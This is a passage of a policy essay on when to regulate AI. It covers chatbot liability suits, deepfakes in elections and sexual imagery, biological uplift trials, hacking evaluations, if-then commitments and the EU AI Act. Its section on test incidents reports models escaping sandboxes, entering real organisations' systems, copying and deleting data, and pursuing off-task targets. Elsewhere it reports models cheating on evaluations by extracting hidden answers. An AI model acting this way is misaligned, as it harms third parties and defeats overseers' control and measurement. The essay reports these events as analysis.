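Liability is supposed to make companies careful before anyone gets hurt, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. But a suit against one company seems to have worked poorly as a warning to others. Adam Raine died almost six months after Garcia's suit made the danger public, yet OpenAI added parental controls only after his parents sued. OpenAI may have thought that a general assistant was different from a companion, or that it would win any suit.

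OpenAI could reasonably think so, because courts have yet to settle the question. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In February a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued the company, accusing it of unfounded safety claims. Four more private suits followed the same day, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. At the start of December, 15 months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

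It is much less certain that earlier rules would have saved either boy. When Sewell Setzer died, Character.AI did not yet show users a message about crisis lines. A suicide protocol would have required one, though nobody can know whether it would have helped. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, while his parents allege that it also helped him plan his death. If both claims are true, a duty to refer users to a crisis line would have changed nothing. A duty to prevent harmful replies might have helped him, but only if it had covered ChatGPT and had worked.

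Even so, liability came too late to be the only safeguard. A company can change its chatbot within days, so the harm is reversible in Gans's sense, and people learn about it mainly through use. Both are reasons to allow the product. But people learn from use only if somebody collects the evidence, and here the evidence stayed in private conversations until grieving parents found it and went to court. A ban in 2023 would have been based on a guess, but a crisis protocol and a duty to report serious incidents would have burdened companies little even if the fears had proved groundless. The reports might also have revealed other cases before Adam Raine's. California's much narrower reporting duty starts more than two years after he died.

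## Deepfakes: feared in elections, harmful elsewhere

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. Before the 2024 elections, most of the public alarm was about deepfakes of politicians, although almost all the deepfake videos counted online in 2019 were pornographic. Congress acted on the predicted harm to elections before it acted on pornographic deepfakes, for which legislators already had numbers.

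### The fear about elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was making it worse. More than two billion people voted that year. In May the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, urged the regulator Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before the UK voted in July, according to *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024). But its researchers had found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections, some of which had yet to take place, and little evidence that AI had stopped anyone from winning, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024).

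Two incidents did a lot to spread the fear. In one, a fake recording circulated two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovakia bans campaigning in the last 48 hours, so he had little chance to reply, and his party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five points. Two exit polls had wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which made the defeat look like a late swing, but the recording cannot explain their error because exit polls question people who have already voted. The party lost by almost 148,000 votes out of about three million cast, a lot for one recording to shift in two days.

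In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording for a political consultant. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the recording took 20 minutes and cost a dollar to make, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the consultant $6 million under existing rules against misleading caller ID. A jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025, so existing law only partly worked.

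Taiwan also voted that January, after deepfake videos had spread hoaxes about its outgoing president. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) found that people quickly exposed both the Taiwanese and the American fakes, and that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective than most had expected.

### What researchers counted afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor checked the fear against 78 cases that WIRED had collected from 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive, then estimated what each deceptive one would have cost to make without AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the other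 39, four were financial scams and 35 were political deceptions.

Actors, impersonators or ordinary editing software could have produced any of the deceptive deepfakes for a few hundred dollars at most. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a real video to make an opposition leader seem to predict his rival's victory. Fakes made without AI were also far more common, appearing seven times as often as AI-generated content in one collection of misinformation about the US election. AI added little risk because anyone who wanted a fake could already get one cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan think that reaching an audience is the hard part, and that most people who believe a fake already agreed with its message.

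Their method has weaknesses. A list of cases that journalists noticed will miss fakes in private chat groups, and it counts a fake that millions of people saw the same as one that hardly anyone saw. The cost estimates are their own, and they had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster. A German Marshall Fund list had 133 entries, although it started in September 2023. Even that is a small number for a year with so many elections.

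The Alan Turing Institute reached a similar conclusion. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the Institute's researchers found no meaningful effect on the British, French or European Parliament results. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-generated content in the British election and 11 across the French and European Parliament elections. The Institute told the UK Parliament that AI accounted for little of the misleading content in 2024, and that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message. It also found no measurable effect on the US result, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

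That is weaker than finding no effect. A fake that moved half a per cent of voters could decide a close race, but its effect would be almost impossible to detect among everything else in a campaign. The evidence is good enough to reject predictions that AI would destabilise societies in 2024, but it can't rule out that a deepfake made someone lose a seat. Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing research, called the findings reassuring in National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*, but said "there can be no complacency".

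The warnings may have helped journalists and platforms catch fakes early. California's new laws probably contributed very little, because a judge blocked one five weeks before the US election and the other had not yet taken effect.

### California's laws in court

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws on 17 September 2024. In July he had denounced a video by Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name Mr Reagan. The video, which Kohls had labelled as parody, used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes after Newsom signed, according to their account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

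| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to | Large online platforms | People who shared the content |
| Main rule | Remove or label election deepfakes that users report | No deceptive AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election; parody needs a label |
| Ruling | 5 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| Why it fell | Conflict with federal law on platforms | Free speech |

Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2655 because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and a state law cannot override it. He did not decide the free speech question. According to Courthouse News, the ruling applied only to the platforms X and Rumble.

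Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. When he first blocked it in October 2024, he called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", the Associated Press (2024) reported. The state argued in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that the law restricted only deliberate falsehoods that cause tangible harm, but Mendez found that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). California therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted that election integrity was a compelling interest, but thought the state should have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. The law was also too vague, since the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

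The labelling rule, which might seem like a mild process rule, failed too. Kohls's lawyers say the required label would not have fitted on his videos, and Mendez thought it would "kill the joke". In effect, American courts apply something close to regulatory restraint to political speech. The state has to justify any restriction, and a reasonable fear is not enough. Mendez himself wrote that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", according to The Washington Times (2025).

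California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their briefs by March 2026. That September, another federal judge sided with a political action committee accused of breaking a different election-deepfake law, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### The 2026 midterms

Few American campaigns used AI in 2024. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) found that campaigns avoided it because their own polls showed that voters distrusted the technology. Two years later, many had changed their minds. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI in May and at least 164 by September. Campaigns eventually spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, *Political campaigns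 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

In the Wesleyan count, 69 per cent of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because researchers found the ads partly by searching for disclaimers. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that 28 states had laws on AI in political ads, most of them about disclosure. There was no federal rule, though, so many of the undisclosed ads may have been legal.

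Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. The losses are weak evidence that AI-generated ads had no effect, because Republicans might have done even worse without them. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. Before the vote, The Express Tribune cited a 2025 study which found that people struggle to recognise deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions.

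*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' worry that voters may also stop believing real footage. A politician caught on camera could then call a genuine video fake. Chatbots are little help to voters who want to check. When the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular ones in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Counts of fakes do not measure doubt about real footage, so the 2024 counts cannot show whether it is growing.

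### Persuasion by conversation

AI that argues with people may have the larger effect. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey, because people gave their own money.

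That November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported an experiment with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The secret influence that people might fear most therefore had little effect, at least on this policy.

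These experiments did not compare conversations with deepfakes, so they are only indirect evidence that conversation is more persuasive. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas voters can hang up. But AI lowers the cost of mass conversation much more than the cost of fakery. A human impersonator could have replaced Biden's cloned voice for a few hundred dollars. To hold a million ten-minute conversations in eight weeks, a campaign would need more than 500 canvassers talking full time.

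Campaigns had already noticed AI's potential to persuade voters. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents might soon phone voters to win them over (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*). Existing law partly covers such calls. A 1991 robocall law generally requires consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, and the FCC decided in 2024 that AI voices count as artificial. California's deepfake laws would not have helped, since a chatbot can argue about taxes without impersonating anyone. This is good evidence for waiting, because legislators who acted on the fears of 2024 wrote rules about fake candidates, and two years later the best evidence of AI persuasion came from chatbots. But AI's ability to persuade has now been measured, so anyone who wants to regulate based on capability no longer has to rely on conjecture.

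### Sexual deepfakes

In 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornographic. Everyone shown in the deepfakes on dedicated pornography sites was a woman. The count covered only publicly available videos. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the problem, and so a reason to play up political fakes, but it found very few.

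In October 2019, California enacted one law that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue and another against deceptive videos of candidates. That December, Congress ordered intelligence officials to report on foreign deepfakes, including any aimed at US elections, but did nothing about sexual ones. In January 2024, the month of the Biden robocall, a post on X with sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views.

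*Don't Panic Yet*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that focusing on elections can divert attention from other harms. Congress's record fits that argument, but California's does not. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign of such a trade-off among the public. Legislators may simply have found it easier to imagine themselves as victims of a fake campaign video.

The push for a federal law came largely from individual victims. In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Some stayed online for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, more than five years after the Deeptrace count.

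The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, real or AI-made, without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find copies. Congress could impose this duty where California could not, because Section 230 does not bind Congress. Digital rights groups object that a platform with 48 hours to decide will often delete lawful posts rather than check them. That could well happen, but the rule covers a much narrower kind of content than California's election laws did. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, using the same strict test that AB 2839 failed.

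Within eight months of the signing, a chatbot was making more sexual images than Deeptrace could have counted by hand. From late December 2025, people on X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented, but even 1% would be about 30,000 images.

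On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Public anger and the threat of enforcement changed the product in about two weeks, much faster than Congress had acted.

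The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions already applied, but victims could not yet use its 48-hour removal rule because platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their systems. The rule would have been a poor remedy anyway, since victims have to find and report an image, and by then other people may have saved it. A rule requiring developers to test image tools before release would apply earlier. This harm is unusually easy to test for, and xAI could have found out in an afternoon whether Grok would undress a stranger in a photo.

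The election case supports waiting, because early laws targeted a harm that turned out much smaller than feared, and courts then struck them down. But someone who favours waiting would also have had to support federal action on sexual deepfakes in 2019, when the harm was already real and had been measured. Regulatory restraint includes a commitment to act once there is evidence of harm, and Congress took more than five years to do so.

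## Biological weapons and hacking: acting on measured capability

Waiting for realised harm is hardest to defend when the first harm could be enormous. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. If somebody used AI to start an epidemic on that scale, a regulator who had waited for evidence of harm would act too late to prevent it. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one in a million would save 15 lives a year on average. But nobody can say whether a given safeguard does that, because there are no past attacks to estimate from.

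Governments and companies therefore have to rely on measured capability. Testers can check whether an AI model can break into a practice network, or whether it helps novices with harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind. So far, the hacking tests have been much more informative than the biological ones.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Nobody had done so, and OpenAI had not measured how much the model would help anyone who tried, so its fear was mostly conjecture. Many researchers mocked the decision, and some called it a publicity stunt.

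OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people how credible they found the models' text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, while a version half its size, already public, scored 6.72. Releasing the full model therefore added very little marginal risk, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

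The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, though it did little harm. The public got the full model nine months late, and the delay gave researchers time to collect evidence that supported releasing it. The greater harm may have been to AI companies' credibility, because the episode gave people a reason to mock the next company that called its own product dangerous.

Anthropic had much better evidence when it held back Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The developer Simon Willison noted that day that the new model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to a small group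 of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could find weaknesses in their own products first. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Some people still suspected exaggeration. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, their main argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead of its rivals, but a weaker reason to think the capability is harmless, because a few months without a catastrophe are little evidence about rare disasters, as the space shuttle's early record showed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute took the same result to mean that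 the gains went beyond a single family of models.

That institute (AISI), a government body, had run its own tests of Mythos Preview. This is probably the most important difference from 2019, when outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what the full GPT-2 could do.

### The biological uplift trials

For biology, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference.

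RAND published an early trial in January 2024. About a dozen teams, mostly of three people, spent seven weeks playing attackers and writing plans. Some had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

OpenAI published its own trial the same month, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the improvement mild at most. But the experts' gain would have been significant if OpenAI had not corrected for making many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues think safety researchers should use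 such corrections sparingly and report results both with and without them, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

Both trials tested models that companies have long since replaced. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a larger effect for Claude Opus 4. The company gave two groups of about ten people up to two days to write a plan. People with only internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had the model with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high.

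Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, and released the model with stricter safeguards. These included filters to block a narrow range of requests about weapons of mass destruction, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. The trial was weak evidence by scientific standards. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

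The strongest trial so far took place that summer, in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for the difficult parts of the work. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

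Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But the people with AI got further on average. More of them reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they did better on one of the easier tasks, though the difference narrowly missed significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

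AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results still make a very big effect unlikely. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect a ratio of 5, which is well above the range that Hong and colleagues found plausible.

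If AI multiplied the number of people able to carry out an attack by 2.6, and the additional people were as likely to want to attack as those already able, the danger would rise by about the same factor. For a harm that could kill millions, that would be a large increase.

### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

AI helps novices much more when they answer biology questions or do biological work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, in a study of 57 novices, those with AI were about four times as accurate on these tasks as those with only the internet.

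Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling equipment and recognising by eye when something has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

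Novices also struggle to use the information a model can provide. Experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language, and they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a beginner may be unable to do. Hong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could process images.

The scoring method also affects the results, because a grader can give a written plan credit for each good part, while someone in a laboratory has to complete every step. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks that people found hardest, and a single obstacle like this keeps the completion rate low however much AI helps with the other steps. If better models remove that obstacle, the completion rate could rise suddenly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate,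 since newer models already make fewer errors of this kind.

People who favour waiting can fairly claim that the written tests overstated the danger. The participants had access to Claude Opus 4 with its safety filters off, so the trial partly tested the model that had worried Anthropic. But the trial's results came nine months after Anthropic had to decide. At worst, the filters inconvenienced some biologists, which is a very minor harm if there was any real chance of a catastrophe. A ban on the model would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

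### Hacking tests from April to December 2026

A biological trial uses a stand-in for the dangerous task, and a person has to do the physical work. In a hacking test, the model does the work itself, and breaking into a practice network is very similar to breaking into a real one. AISI's hacking tests are therefore better evidence than biological trials of what a model could do to a victim.

AISI uses simulated company networks, including The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)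 on Zero Energy, a much harder network.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
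| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the result because The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, with nobody trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI admitted it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

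AISI designed Zero Energy to answer some of these objections. It spent five months building the network with a security firm, followed many of the practices that experts recommend, and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still got through every time. A typical success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

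Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network. The conditions somewhat favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, found clearer limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level.

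The speed of improvement matters as much as any single result. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. If a lawmaker had commissioned a year-long study in April 2026, the study would have covered models that could barely finish The Last Ones, yet a model completed Zero Energy before the year was over.

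### When models under test entered real systems

In July 2026, some of the evidence progressed from measured capability to actual incidents, which the tests themselves caused. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, in the incident that reached Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, and Meta had a similar case. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected.

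AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic during a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* found that models had acted outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs, and that some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a person rejected harmful code that a model had submitted to a public software project.

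At least one of the other incidents did cause small-scale harm, when a Claude model copied user data from a real company and deleted records. Dealing with a break-in like that would probably cost more than the thousand dollars in Schwarz's test for a new rule.

In AISI's test, models went out of bounds in about 1 run in 12. Anthropic's first search found six runs among roughly 141,000 in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, so the rate in ordinary testing could be between those figures or outside them. All the models were doing hacking exercises with safeguards off, which almost no member of the public could ask them to do.

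The incidents do show that evidence can exist for months before anyone sees it. One of Anthropic's cases dated from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. If a government had been waiting that spring for a first incident, one would already have happened. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed operational failures, but by September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

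Restricting a model's release would not have prevented any of this, because the harm came from tests that companies and governments run before release or in private. Ordinary precautions, such as disconnecting test systems from the internet and monitoring them as they run, would have helped more. AISI has since changed its methods. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), its testers simulated the whole environment so that no action could affect anyone. They found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

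### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to add a specific safeguard if a model reaches a set level of capability. The company chooses both in advance, ideally before any of its models comes close to that level. People who think the danger is imaginary can accept such a promise because the safeguard never takes effect if they are right, and people who fear the danger can accept it because nobody has to be hurt first. On the four-level scale, conjecture is enough to justify making the promise, and measured capability triggers the safeguard.

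OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, includes a threshold for hacking called Critical. OpenAI says a model can reach it, for example, by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only the lower threshold, High. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical capability in its new Astra model. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reported that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to be rated Critical, and that OpenAI delayed public access and added containment measures.

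So the promise worked in at least one sense. OpenAI had described the danger almost three years earlier, when no model was close to posing it, and then changed what it did because of a test result. AISI's results in December support the rating.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 followed the same logic, except that the trigger was doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A rule like that applies the weak form of the precautionary principle. It will also produce more false alarms, especially in biology, where a convincing negative result takes months of laboratory work. Those false alarms are acceptable when the safeguard is a filter, but they would be a serious problem if it were a ban.

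One objection is that companies change the thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up. Some revision is reasonable, because a threshold based on conjecture should change when better evidence arrives. The laboratory trial, for example, is a good reason to rely less on written plans. But the company deciding on the change would lose money by keeping its promise, and its competitors may have promised nothing. Governments can set their own limits, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

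Tests can also understate what a model can do, in which case the safeguard comes too late. For some of its hacking tests, AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can compare models over time. AISI says this makes models look less capable than they are, and that without the limit the latest ones succeed too often for it to calculate a result. A single test result can also go out of date within weeks. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, and a newer version completed it a month later.

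Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden answers (METR, 2026). Counting these attempts as successes could overstate the model's skill at the intended task, while counting them as failures could understate what it would do for a user who doesn't mind cheating. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's summary before publication, so the summary is less independent than it might appear.

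A company can allow for these errors by setting its threshold well below the level it fears and by testing again as its methods improve. Both precautions work reasonably well for a closed model. If a later test shows that an earlier test missed something, the company can tighten the filters, restrict access or withdraw the model.

### Open-weight release cannot be undone

None of those remedies is available for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If testers discover a month after release that the model has crossed a threshold, it is too late to apply them. The same testing error is therefore much more serious for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

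AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' built-in refusals hardly slowed the testers down. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the test, and $1.19 for the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

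If the gap holds, an open-weight model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra will arrive between March and June 2027. It may not hold, since AISI cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the jump that closed models made in April. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading US models.

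Developers could try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model. In October 2026, AISI reported on a method that removes hazardous data before a biological model is trained. The method was effective, but further training might undo its effect. A developer who relies on it should therefore test the model both before and after such training.

There are good reasons to release open-weight models anyway. A hospital can run one without sharing patients' data, researchers can study how it works, and no company can change it or take it away. Holding a model back also achieves little if a competitor releases an equivalent the following month. These arguments seem strong enough to justify releasing most models, which cannot do anything very dangerous.

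For the most capable models, the value of a four-to-seven-month delay depends largely on what defenders can do in that time. The delay is useful in hacking because Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, and a company can often fix a flaw within days, although getting everyone to install the fix takes longer. It is much less useful in biology. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took about 11 months to reach the public after the virus's genome was published. An open-weight model that could help novices start an epidemic would be available long before any such defence, so the only useful time to test it is before release.

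## The European Union's AI Act: rules before harm, then postponement

The European Union (EU) has adopted an unusually broad set of AI rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In July 2026, legislators postponed many of the strictest conditions days before they were due to apply.

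### Precaution in EU law

The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only once, in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes it a basis of environmental policy without defining it. In February 2000 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, argued in a communication that the principle also covers human, animal and plant health. Under the communication, officials should first assess the science, and politicians may act if there are reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is incomplete. Politicians should keep any measure proportionate, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and leave the measure open to review as evidence arrives.

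This is a careful version of the weak form. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though the evidence that it endangered people was incomplete. But the court also ruled that precaution could not rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". EU law therefore requires slightly more than conjecture on the four-level scale.

The AI Act does not invoke the precautionary principle by name. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the single market, and its design comes from product safety law. It still does fairly well on the European Commission's 2000 tests for precautionary measures, because its duties get heavier as the risk rises and the Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year.

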